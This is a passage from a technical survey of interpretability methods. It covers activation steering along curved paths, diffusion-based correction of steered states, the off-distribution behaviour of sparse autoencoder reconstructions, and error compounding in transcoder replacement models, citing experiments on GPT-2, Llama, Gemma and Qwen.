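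The researchers then took states for a mean of 300 and tried to steer them to a mean of 500. The straight-line method added half the difference between the average "700" state and the average "300" state. The predictions reached a mean of 500, but their spread was far too large. Following the fitted curve moved the mean and kept the spread much closer to 100. Another method, which followed directions learned by a series of linear classifiers, also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

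The curve alone doesn't explain the failure. If the model's logits were exactly those of a normal distribution, they would form a parabola, and the average of the parabolas for 300 and 700 is the parabola for 500 with the same width:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(n-300)^2 + (n-700)^2\big] = (n-500)^2 + 40{,}000.$$

The constant has no effect on the probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues describe this intervention at the last layer, where only normalisation and one matrix remain. An ideal model would therefore have passed the straight-line test or produced a slightly too narrow spread. The real model presumably failed because its logits only roughly follow the parabola. Whether a state off the curve causes problems depends on the computation that follows.

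The wide predictions may come from states that prompts can also produce. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A straight-line push could have landed near the uncertain states that follow such a switch. It would still have missed its target, but the resulting states would be off-distribution only relative to lists with a steady mean. Comparing the steered states with those from just after a switch would settle this.

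Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran a broader test on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the layer-28 states that led to it, and they fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the start and end states along the first curve, and $s$ turns a position into a state, the two ways of steering are

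$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

Even before any intervention, distances along the state curve tracked distances along the output curve much better than straight-line distances did:

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
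| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then inserted 50 states along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved path, probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for states that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve. The path they found traced the bend in the state curve.

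The unrelated tokens are good evidence that the straight path took the network somewhere abnormal for this task, but the jumps are weaker evidence. To score a path, Wurgaft and colleagues add up how far its outputs are from the output curve, a measure that *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also adopts. But that curve comes from questions with a single correct day. An output split evenly between Monday and Friday is far from the curve, yet it would be a sensible answer if a meeting could be on either day.

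Most points on the curve are no more reachable by a prompt than those on the line, because no day lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Both paths also have the same endpoints, so a researcher who replaces the average "Tuesday" state with the average "Friday" state gets the same result either way. The choice of path matters for partial shifts and for strengths that go beyond the target, where a straight line keeps moving away from the curve.

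How well straight-line steering works depends on how sharply the natural states curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this on artificial surfaces with adjustable curvature. Straight-line steering worked tolerably on gently curved surfaces but broke down on sharply curved ones, increasingly so at higher strengths.

A curved steering path can still pass through unnatural states. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to move a state in three steps, each of which depends on the current state, the token position and a description of the desired concept. On concepts not seen in training, it scored 1.015 out of 2 in Gemma 2 2B on a combined measure of concept, fluency and instruction following, compared with 0.837 for a one-step version and 0.762 for prompting. The learned paths are curved, but training rewarded only the desired text and distinct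 directions for different concepts. Nothing in it kept states near natural ones, so the higher scores don't show that the states are more natural.

### Pulling a steered state back

Fitting a curve requires knowing what it should represent, which is easy for weekdays and hard for honesty. Luo and colleagues' diffusion model of natural states needs no such knowledge. During training, they mix each natural state $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

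$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and train the model to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the state to the noise. Following the predictions backwards turns noise into something that resembles a natural state. To correct a steered state, they mix it half and half with noise ($t = 0.5$) and run the process backwards in 20 steps. The noise blurs unusual details, and the model fills them in with more typical ones. A larger $t$ gives it more freedom to change the state.

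They tested this on 500 SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on three personas, and on steering towards positive or negative sentiment. Another language model judged how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. In each test, the corrected states produced text that expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. With the evil persona, for example, the uncorrected vector at strength 2 and the corrected one at strength 3 had the same fluency score. In the sentiment tests, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average state.

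Weakening the vector can't alone explain these gains, because it would only move the results along the same trade-off between concept and fluency, and the correction improved the trade-off itself. Luo and colleagues infer that some SAE features fail to steer as described because the steered state is unnatural, not only because the description is wrong. If so, researchers may sometimes reject a correct explanation because their test put the model in an unnatural state.

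But the correction also changes the intervention. For natural states with a Gaussian distribution, we can work out by how much. Let $S$ be their standard deviation along some direction, on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With $t = 0.5$ and an ideal diffusion model, the share of a push that survives is

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + 1}}.$$

A push along a direction with $S = 3$ keeps 95% of its size, one with $S = 1$ keeps 71%, and one with $S = 0.1$ keeps only 10%. The correction therefore shrinks a push more when natural states vary less along its direction. Real states aren't Gaussian, so these figures are only a guide. But the corrected experiment may barely test what a direction does if natural states hardly vary along it.

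The correction can also add a concept that the researcher didn't steer towards. In the Rome-and-Italy example, steering towards Rome alone might produce the state (1,0). A diffusion model trained on natural states could change this to (1,1) by adding Italy, or to (0,0) by removing Rome. If it adds Italy and the answer changes, the researcher can't attribute the change to the Rome direction.

The diffusion model also doesn't take the prompt or the states at other positions as input, so it can return a typical state that is wrong for the prompt. Luo and colleagues list both limitations and suggest giving the model the original state to reduce the information lost. This information loss is small on average. When they applied the same process to unsteered states, the Llama model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, about a quarter of the rise that SAE reconstructions caused.

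None of this matters much to a developer who only wants fluent text with a certain tone. A researcher who wants to know what a vector does should measure how much of it remains after the correction and what else the correction changed. They could then apply those other changes without the steering vector to see whether they produce the effect.

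## Reconstructions from sparse autoencoders

Researchers steer a network in order to change its behaviour. When they replace an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they hope to change nothing. The SAE reads the activation $x$, rebuilds it from a few dozen features as $\hat{x}$, and the rest of the network runs on $\hat{x}$. If the output stays the same, the features presumably contain what the later layers need. But the reconstruction is never exact, and the difference is the error vector

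$$e = x - \hat{x}.$$

When a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces an activation, the later layers receive a vector that the network did not compute, even though nobody has mixed two inputs or pushed the state in a chosen direction. By Grant and colleagues' measure, reconstructions lie farther from natural states than natural states lie from one another, but this distance does not measure how the network responds to them.

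### Why a small error can have a large effect

A standard SAE learns by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term is the squared length of the error and the second penalises the feature strengths $f_i$, so that most of them become zero. (Some newer SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.) To report how good an SAE is, researchers usually divide the average squared error by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained.

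Squared error weights all directions equally, but the later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose activations vary equally in 4,096 directions and only one of them carries the answer. An SAE that omits this direction and copies all the others explains 99.98% of the variance, yet the network can no longer get the answer right. An SAE that instead omits 2,000 directions that don't affect the later layers explains only 51% of the variance but leaves the output unchanged.

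For small errors, the KL divergence between the original output probabilities and the altered ones is roughly

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output is to a shift in each direction. If the error has length $\varepsilon$ and points in a random direction, the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$, where $d$ is the dimension and $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ adds up the sensitivities. If the output depended on only one direction, an error along it would cause $d$ times the divergence of a random error, or 768 times in GPT-2 small.

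In practice, squared error predicts disruption better than these extremes suggest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that squared error follows a clean power law with both KL divergence and the rise in prediction loss, as long as the number of active features is fixed and only the size of the SAE varies. The relationship can fail to hold when researchers change the number of active features after training. So among similar SAEs, a lower error means less disruption, though the disruption could still be greater than an error of that size should cause.

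### Gurnee's comparison with random points

Wes Gurnee tested reconstructions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 on GPT-2 small, using publicly available SAEs for the residual stream with 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance $\varepsilon$ to its reconstruction, then picked a random point at the same distance from the original. Working one layer at a time on 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced every token's activation with its reconstruction in one run and with the random point in another.

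The reconstructions changed the output far more than the random points did, with 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence, depending on the layer, and 2 to 4 times the increase in loss. Gurnee called the errors pathological because, on the sphere of points at distance $\varepsilon$, SAE reconstructions seemed to fall consistently in a part where the model performs worse.

The damage came from the direction of the reconstruction error rather than from shrinkage, which was an obvious possible cause. Shrinkage is a side effect of the penalty on feature strengths. If an activation consists of a single feature with strength $a$, the SAE minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the strength it assigns to the feature. The best choice is $f = a - \lambda/2$, which is always too small, so reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals. But when Gurnee shortened the original activation to the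 reconstruction's length and kept its direction, the output hardly changed. Lengthening the reconstruction to match the original slightly increased the divergence.

Gurnee also checked whether errors were adding up across many positions, since reconstruction errors might all point in the same direction, while random errors tend to cancel. Replacing the activation at only one token reduced every effect, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as a random point did.

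Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. For single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions caused about as much divergence as a typical random point, while many others caused far more. The tokens with the largest gaps had no obvious theme. They seemed rarer, but Gurnee found no correlation between a token's frequency and its gap. In SAEs for attention outputs, the reconstructions caused only 0.9 to 1.7 times the divergence of random points. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, since the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers and an attention output comes from just one.

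Gurnee offered several explanations without settling on one. Some information may need many features active at once. For example, GPT-2 encodes a token's position in about 20 dimensions, so an SAE with a tight limit on active features may leave out much of this information. Some features may be nonlinear, the SAEs may have needed more training, GPT-2 may be unusual, or the random points may have been too weak a comparison.

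### A fairer random direction

The last explanation has held up best. Gurnee gave the example of activations that fill only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, in a network whose output depends little on the rest. A random error has half of its squared length in those other dimensions, so it causes half the divergence of an equally long error within the 500 that matter. That alone makes reconstructions look twice as harmful as random points. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 4.5 would require the activations and the network's sensitivity to be concentrated in about 22% of the dimensions.

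Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with random errors that follow the natural variation of activations. To make each error, they took the difference between two activations unrelated to the one they were altering and scaled it to length $\varepsilon$. In one version, they drew both activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, and in another they used two real activations.

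They avoided the more obvious choice, a step from the original state towards another one, because it also subtracts part of the original. Moving a fifth of the way, for example, removes a fifth of the original state. They confirmed in measurements that directions containing this subtraction changed the output more.

If natural activations have covariance $S$, the average divergence for the new baseline is roughly

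$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, \frac{\mathrm{tr}(FS)}{\mathrm{tr}(S)},$$

which is larger than $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$ if the output is more sensitive to the directions in which natural states vary most. This was the case in GPT-2. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with ordinary random points, but their new baselines were generally much closer to the reconstructions. At layer 6 they nearly matched, for SAEs with various numbers of active features. The match was poorer at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim left that unexplained.

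They conclude that reconstruction errors are no longer pathologically large, which is fair, but the standard is modest. Their baseline adds the difference between the activations for two unrelated texts to the state, so a reconstruction error does about as much damage as an equal amount of irrelevant content. A model trained to keep what matters might be expected to do less damage. They also compared averages, as they acknowledge, so the minority of very damaging reconstructions that Gurnee found could still be unusual by this standard.

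*The Geometric Wall* (2026), which relates SAE errors at different layers to the shape of the activations there, still cites the older finding that reconstructions can raise the loss several times as much as random errors of the same size. The finding is correct, but it depends on using a kind of random error that natural variation rarely resembles.

### Activation plateaus and synthetic activations

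The experiments described so far measure the output at a fixed distance from the original activation. Earlier, Heimersheim and Mendel had moved a GPT-2 activation gradually and measured how the final layer changed. They found a plateau around natural activations, where small shifts had little effect, and then a sudden large change beyond it. They found no plateaus around random points drawn from a Gaussian matched to the natural activations. Plateaus might reflect error correction. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere slightly, and later layers have to ignore the interference.

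This suggests a way to test whether a state is functionally normal. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved 1,000 activations towards various targets in 100 steps of length 0.5. The activations came from the last token of ten-token prompts, near the start of GPT-2 small, where they typically have a length of about 56. For each run, the researchers recorded where the final layer's activation changed fastest. They measured this change by straight-line distance rather than change in the output probabilities, because the softmax alone can create a plateau in those probabilities. For example, if the gap between two tokens' logits falls steadily from 10 to −10, the first token keeps over 99% of their joint probability for the first quarter of the way.

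The targets included real activations, their SAE reconstructions, Gaussian random points and synthetic activations assembled from SAE features. To make the synthetic activations, the researchers replaced each feature active in a real activation with one that is active about equally often in text. In a more structured version, they also matched the angles between the strongest feature and the others. The last column below gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the fastest changes occur at the same distances as for real targets and 1 if the two sets of distances don't overlap.

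| Target | Average distance at the fastest change | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 20.7 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, structured | 21.7 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, matched for frequency only | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian random point | 26.2 | 0.45 |

Reconstructions behaved almost exactly like natural activations and also had plateaus around them. So a state can fail a test of typicality, as reconstructions did in Grant and colleagues' measurements, and still produce a nearly normal response in the later layers.

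The test is lenient, however, because the path towards a reconstruction runs close to the path towards the real activation whenever the error is short compared with the distance to the target. That distance averaged about 40, so an error of length 5 typically turns the path by at most about 7 degrees. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured progress as a share of the distance to the target, the difference between reconstructions and real activations rose from 0.02 to 0.11. They tested only one layer of one small model and altered one token. Their results do not conflict with Gurnee's, because an error can change the output probabilities somewhat without shifting the point at which the final layer changes fastest.

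Synthetic activations are a harder case, and they resemble what researchers create when they switch features on and off. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents", meaning an arbitrary collection of features. Their first experiment gives mixed evidence for this. With progress measured as a share of the distance, randomly chosen features scored 0.19 and the structured version scored 0.22, so the extra structure brought no benefit, although they describe the random choice as the weakest. Their plateau experiment supports the conclusion better, because the final layer changed sooner when they moved away from synthetic activations than when they moved away from real ones. The structured version did no better than Gaussian random points, and the version matched only for frequency did worse.

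An SAE that reconstructs real states well may therefore still produce abnormal states when a researcher edits its features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) gives a further reason not to infer the effects of editing from reconstruction quality. Across six SAEs for the same site in Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly features' effects account for the model's behaviour when researchers combine them.

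### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation $x$ predicts a good deal of the SAE error $e$, so the error is not just random noise. They used about 150,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model to find the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ comes closest to $e$, then tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. Predictions of the error's squared length were better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in most cases.

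An SAE would produce this pattern if it never represented some direction $u$ of length 1, because its error would then always include $uu^\top x$, an exact linear function of the activation $x$. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, but it can't be the main cause, because the predicted error would then point along the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

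Reconstructions that omit some directions are unnatural because they vary too little, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an SAE drops 200 of 4,096 uncorrelated directions and copies the rest. The typical Mahalanobis distance then falls from 64 to 62.4, just below the range that contains 95% of natural states. A check with only an upper limit would miss this drop.

The nonlinear part of the error, which $Bx$ doesn't predict, may be harder to eliminate. When Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes in the middle layers, larger ones had less linear error, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same for a given number of active features. A slower, more thorough way of choosing features reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part nearly unchanged. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

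To find out whether the nonlinear part of the error affects the output, Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy returned. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. The nonlinear part therefore contains information the network uses, although new SAEs trained on the error captured it less well than the linear part.

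Errors can also matter because later layers use them to build features. Researchers examined this in Gemma 2 2B with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They studied a circuit of SAE features and error terms. When they replaced most of the error terms at the last word with averages, the circuit's faithfulness score, which compares outputs, dropped to 0.13. Resetting just 25 features in each of two later layers to their original values brought it back to roughly 0.8. The errors had evidently carried information that earlier SAEs did not capture but later ones could represent. The errors may also affect the verb by other routes, since restoring a feature can compensate for damage that reached the output elsewhere.

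Leaving out the reconstruction error doesn't always make predictions worse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes reconstructions that predict the next token better than the original activations do. Adding back the part of the error perpendicular to the prediction raised the loss by 0.33 and removed the advantage. But if the aim is to explain the original network, a gain in accuracy is also a departure from its behaviour. Gurnee preferred KL divergence for a related reason: a reconstruction can leave the correct token's probability unchanged while changing the probabilities of all the others.

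### Massive activations

The usual measure of reconstruction error has a more basic flaw in many models. At a few tokens, often including the first, some coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values. These massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

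An SAE can then score very well by reconstructing that one direction. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) splits into

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the error outside PC1 is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported error. The table gives results for five of the models Delisle and Tan tested. The last two columns show how much the loss rose when reconstructions replaced the activations at one middle layer.

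| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside PC1 | Rise in loss | Rise in loss, PC1 bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

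The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance but miss a third of the variance outside PC1. Their total error is about 180 times smaller than that of the Gemma SAEs, yet they raise the loss more. Losses in different models are only roughly comparable, but a gap that large shows that explained variance is a poor guide to the effect on the output. The error outside PC1 is more informative, though it doesn't predict the rise in loss well either. The Llama and Pythia SAEs have similar errors outside PC1 but raise the loss by very different amounts.

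In the bypass, Delisle and Tan remove the PC1 component from the activation before passing it to the SAE, then add it back unchanged to the reconstruction. This cut the rise in loss by 44% in Qwen and by 1% to 11% in the other models. One reason is that the result keeps part of the original activation, so one would expect it to be somewhat closer to natural states. The Qwen SAE also reconstructed the remaining directions much better with PC1 removed.

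The problem affects some publicly released SAEs more than others. The median error outside PC1 was about twice the total error in Google's Gemma Scope 2, but only 2% to 5% higher than the total in the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. For Qwen Scope it was 99 times the total, but the two errors were almost the same once Delisle and Tan left out the few activations with extreme lengths, as the SAEs' developers had done in training.

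Massive activations could also have distorted Lee and Heimersheim's comparison, but they don't seem to have driven the results. A Gaussian fitted to activations that vary mostly along PC1 would produce random errors that also point mostly along PC1. The second baseline used pairs of real activations instead, and few pairs would include a massive one, since only about 1.4% of the GPT-2 tokens in Delisle and Tan's sample had very large activations. The two baselines gave nearly the same results.

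Many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuild the first principal component (PC1) of the activations from several features that each point only partly along it, which distorts tests that delete single features. Suppose two features have directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), where the first coordinate is PC1. At strength 100 each, they add up to (100, 0) because their second coordinates cancel. Deleting the first feature leaves (50, −87), so the second coordinate goes from zero to a large value. The network may respond strongly to this leftover value, which exists only because of how the SAE divided up the activation.

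Delisle and Tan's measurements fit this account. In four models, removing only the part of a feature's contribution outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from deleting the whole feature. The set of features with the largest deletion effects was also close to arbitrary. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 did not reappear when they retrained the SAE from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. With the bypass, most of the top 50 did reappear. So a feature can look important in an ablation test because the ablation itself created an unnatural state.

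### Training on the output

If squared error is a poor proxy for the effect on the output, researchers can train the SAE on the output instead. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced this approach in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). The SAE is trained inside the frozen network, without squared error in the objective. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how the layers after the SAE process the reconstruction, and training minimises the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones.

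This allows the SAE to ignore anything that doesn't affect the output, which is the aim. It also removes the only term that kept reconstructions close to the originals. Suppose a network reads its answer from coordinate $t$ and has a second unit that would supply the same answer from coordinate $r$, but $r$ is zero on all natural text. An end-to-end SAE could set $t$ to zero and write the answer into $r$. The output would match perfectly, although the network would be using a hidden pathway that it never uses on real text. Braun and colleagues raise this concern themselves, noting that the network might compute its output by "an importantly different pathway". To counteract it, they add a further term to the loss:

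$$L = L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{sparsity}} + L_{\text{downstream}}.$$

The last term is the squared error between the activations of later layers in the altered run and in the original one. In the example, it would penalise the SAE if the second unit's activity appeared in those layers. It still permits errors at the SAE's own layer if the later layers don't pass them on. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that, with this term, the SAE may again learn some features that matter less to the output.

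Lee and Heimersheim tested both kinds of end-to-end SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. They note that end-to-end SAEs generally combine a low KL divergence with a large squared error. Training on the output therefore moves reconstructions farther from the original activations in straight-line distance. That doesn't prove the reconstructions are less typical, since a reconstruction can be far from its own original and close to some other natural activation.

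Another result from Lee and Heimersheim makes it more likely that end-to-end SAE reconstructions are further off-distribution than those of ordinary SAEs. When they added single features to the activations, end-to-end features changed the output less than features from ordinary SAEs with a similar number of active features. They had expected the opposite. They suggest that end-to-end features spread more evenly over all directions, including those in which natural activations hardly vary. If so, the reconstruction errors may spread out too, and an error of the same length would then be larger relative to natural variation. Comparing the Mahalanobis distances of both kinds of reconstruction would test this directly.

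They also moved activations along the error directions, beyond the length of the errors themselves. With ordinary SAEs, the output changed about as much as it did in their natural-variation baseline. With end-to-end SAEs, it hardly changed up to a distance of around 50, then changed abruptly. (Two natural activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.) End-to-end training had evidently found directions to which the output is insensitive, but only over a limited range. If a reconstruction lies near the end of that range, a small further change, such as an edit to one feature, could have a large effect that is little evidence of what the feature does. Errors from other SAEs in the same network could also push the activation out of that range.

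A compromise is to keep the squared error and add the KL divergence. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) does this in a short final phase of training, which avoids most of the extra computation that full end-to-end training needs (up to ten times as much). The squared error should limit how far the reconstructions drift from the original activations, but the effect on interpretability was mixed and depended on the type of SAE and the task. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* instead leaves the SAE unchanged and makes small adjustments to the network's weights so that reconstructions disrupt the later layers less. The adjusted network, however, is no longer quite the one that the researchers set out to explain.

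## Replacement models that run on their own outputs

An SAE reconstruction usually replaces the activation at one layer, and the original network computes everything else. A replacement model has a transcoder in place of every MLP, so each transcoder after the first receives a state that earlier ones have already altered.

Dunefsky et al. and Ameisen et al. train transcoders only on true inputs from the original network, so training doesn't prepare them for inputs that contain other transcoders' errors. Suppose the layer-3 transcoder drops a little of the information about Italy when the replacement model runs on "The Colosseum is in". The layer-4 transcoder then makes its usual error and a second one caused by its slightly wrong input, and the layer-5 transcoder receives both.

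A test can avoid giving the transcoders off-distribution inputs by running the original network alongside the replacement model and giving each transcoder the input its MLP receives in the original. This measures how well each transcoder imitates its own MLP. Running the replacement model on its own outputs instead tests whether the transcoders work together, on states that none of them received in training.

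### How errors compound

Let $M$ be one layer of the original network and $T$ the same layer with a transcoder instead of the MLP. If the true input is $x$ and the free-running model supplies $\tilde{x}$, the error after this layer is

$$T(\tilde{x}) - M(x) = \big[T(x) - M(x)\big] + \big[T(\tilde{x}) - T(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error on the true input, which training makes small. The second is the layer's response to the error it inherited, which depends on the slope of $T$, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Training constrains the slope less because it optimizes for correct outputs on natural states, and inherited errors can point in directions where natural states hardly vary.

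A made-up example shows how much the slope matters. Let $e$ be the error as a fraction of the state's length, and suppose each layer multiplies the inherited error by $g$ and adds 0.02 of its own:

$$e' = g\,e + 0.02.$$

Starting from zero, the error reaches about 0.91 after 18 layers if $g = 1.1$ and about 0.17 if $g = 0.9$. After another 18 layers, it would reach about 6 with $g = 1.1$, while with $g = 0.9$ it would stay below 0.2 at any depth. The transcoders are equally accurate on true inputs in both cases, so their accuracy on those inputs doesn't determine how well the replacement model will run. This calculation treats the error as a single number, but real errors also have directions and can partly cancel.

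Errors also don't always build up gradually. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) studied the keys that a language model stores for its attention heads, which help determine how much attention each earlier token receives. The experiment replaced the keys in the first few layers of a 28-layer model with substitutes that had an average cosine similarity of 0.822 to the correct ones. When the substitutes were random noise, replacing the keys in a single layer cut the model's score from 0.665 to 0.030, although the other 27 layers kept their exact keys. When the substitutes were the nearest real keys from other texts, the score was 0.695 with one layer replaced and 0.745 with three. It began to decline at around eight layers and reached zero only when all 28 were replaced. Stored keys are not MLP outputs, so these numbers don't carry over to transcoders. But they show that an unnatural error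 in one layer can ruin the model's output even when a natural error of the same size may have to affect many layers to do so.

One remedy for compounding errors is to train the transcoders together while the replacement model runs on its own outputs, so that each transcoder is trained on the altered states. However, this also allows their errors to cancel. If the layer-4 transcoder adds 3 too much to some coordinate and the layer-5 transcoder subtracts 3 too much, the output is right even though both imitations are wrong. Giving the layer-5 transcoder the true input would reveal its error.

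Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, distinguish three protocols: giving every stand-in clean inputs, letting errors propagate, and replacing one layer at a time. They argue that a mechanistically faithful stand-in would score similarly on all three. Their own method splits the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. When the evaluation protocol differed from the training protocol, this method held up better than methods trained end to end, as one would expect if end-to-end training lets errors cancel.

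### How often the outputs match

The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5% when its inputs come from the original model. Running on its own outputs, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time on prompts without easy tokens. Including easy tokens would presumably have raised this figure, because a small error rarely changes a confident prediction.

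Ameisen and colleagues' result is hard to compare with newer ones because the prompts differ. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that a replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. Their prompts came from templates for an AI agent's memory system, and each broke off partway through a fixed data format. At one stage, the next token had to begin one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. The original model is probably much more confident on such prompts than on Ameisen and colleagues' prompts. The figure is also informative only if the replacement model ran without correction terms for its errors, since those force the outputs to agree.

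Even a near-perfect match on these prompts did not guarantee that the features explained the behaviour. In the same small model, Mao and colleagues ablated the ten main features of the circuits for extracting facts and for answering from memory, and this had no more effect than ablating random active features from the same layers. The computation may be spread over more features or run through attention, which the transcoders don't replace.

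Image generation is a less strict test than next-token matching, because two pictures of a cat can differ in thousands of pixels and still count as the same, while a next-token match fails whenever a different token ranks first. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in FLUX.1, a model that turns noise into a picture over four steps, and kept the original MLPs in the other 41 blocks. They used 512 image prompts and added no correction terms. Small errors could build up over 16 layers and four steps, but the pictures remained qualitatively the same.

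*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested transcoders in an image classifier. Performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position. This is consistent with errors compounding across layers, although the paper attributes the difficulty to the early layers' processing of image patches, which may be harder to imitate.

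Lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily make a replacement model better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a replacement from a model's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and passing the result through one learned matrix. In Gemma 3 4B, this replacement reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but matched the final output probabilities better. The comparison may favour the neuron-based replacement, since the matrix's training included a penalty for mismatched probabilities. Still, much of what the transcoders reconstruct apparently makes little difference to the output.

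### The local replacement model

A replacement model that picks a different token on half of the prompts is a poor basis for explaining what the original did on any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a local replacement model for each prompt, which they build in four steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and save its attention patterns, the numbers by which it normalises each state, and every MLP output $y^l$.
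2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder, whose output on the true input is $\hat{y}^l$, and add the fixed error $\varepsilon^l = y^l - \hat{y}^l$ at each token position.
3. Fix the attention patterns at their saved values, so that each head copies information between positions in set proportions.
4. Fix the normalising numbers too, so that each state is divided by the same number whatever happens to it.

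The resulting model reproduces the original's output exactly. The first MLP's stand-in receives the correct input, and its output plus the error is $\hat{y}^1 + \varepsilon^1 = y^1$, so the next layer also receives the correct input. The same argument applies at every later layer, up to the logits. Freezing the attention and normalisation introduces no error, since they are fixed at the values the original computed on this prompt.

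This agreement is not evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLPs well. If the transcoder always output zero, the errors would be $\varepsilon^l = y^l$, so the fixed error terms would supply every MLP output and the local replacement model would still match the original exactly. Only a change to the internal state can reveal the difference, because the real MLPs would respond to it and the fixed terms would not.

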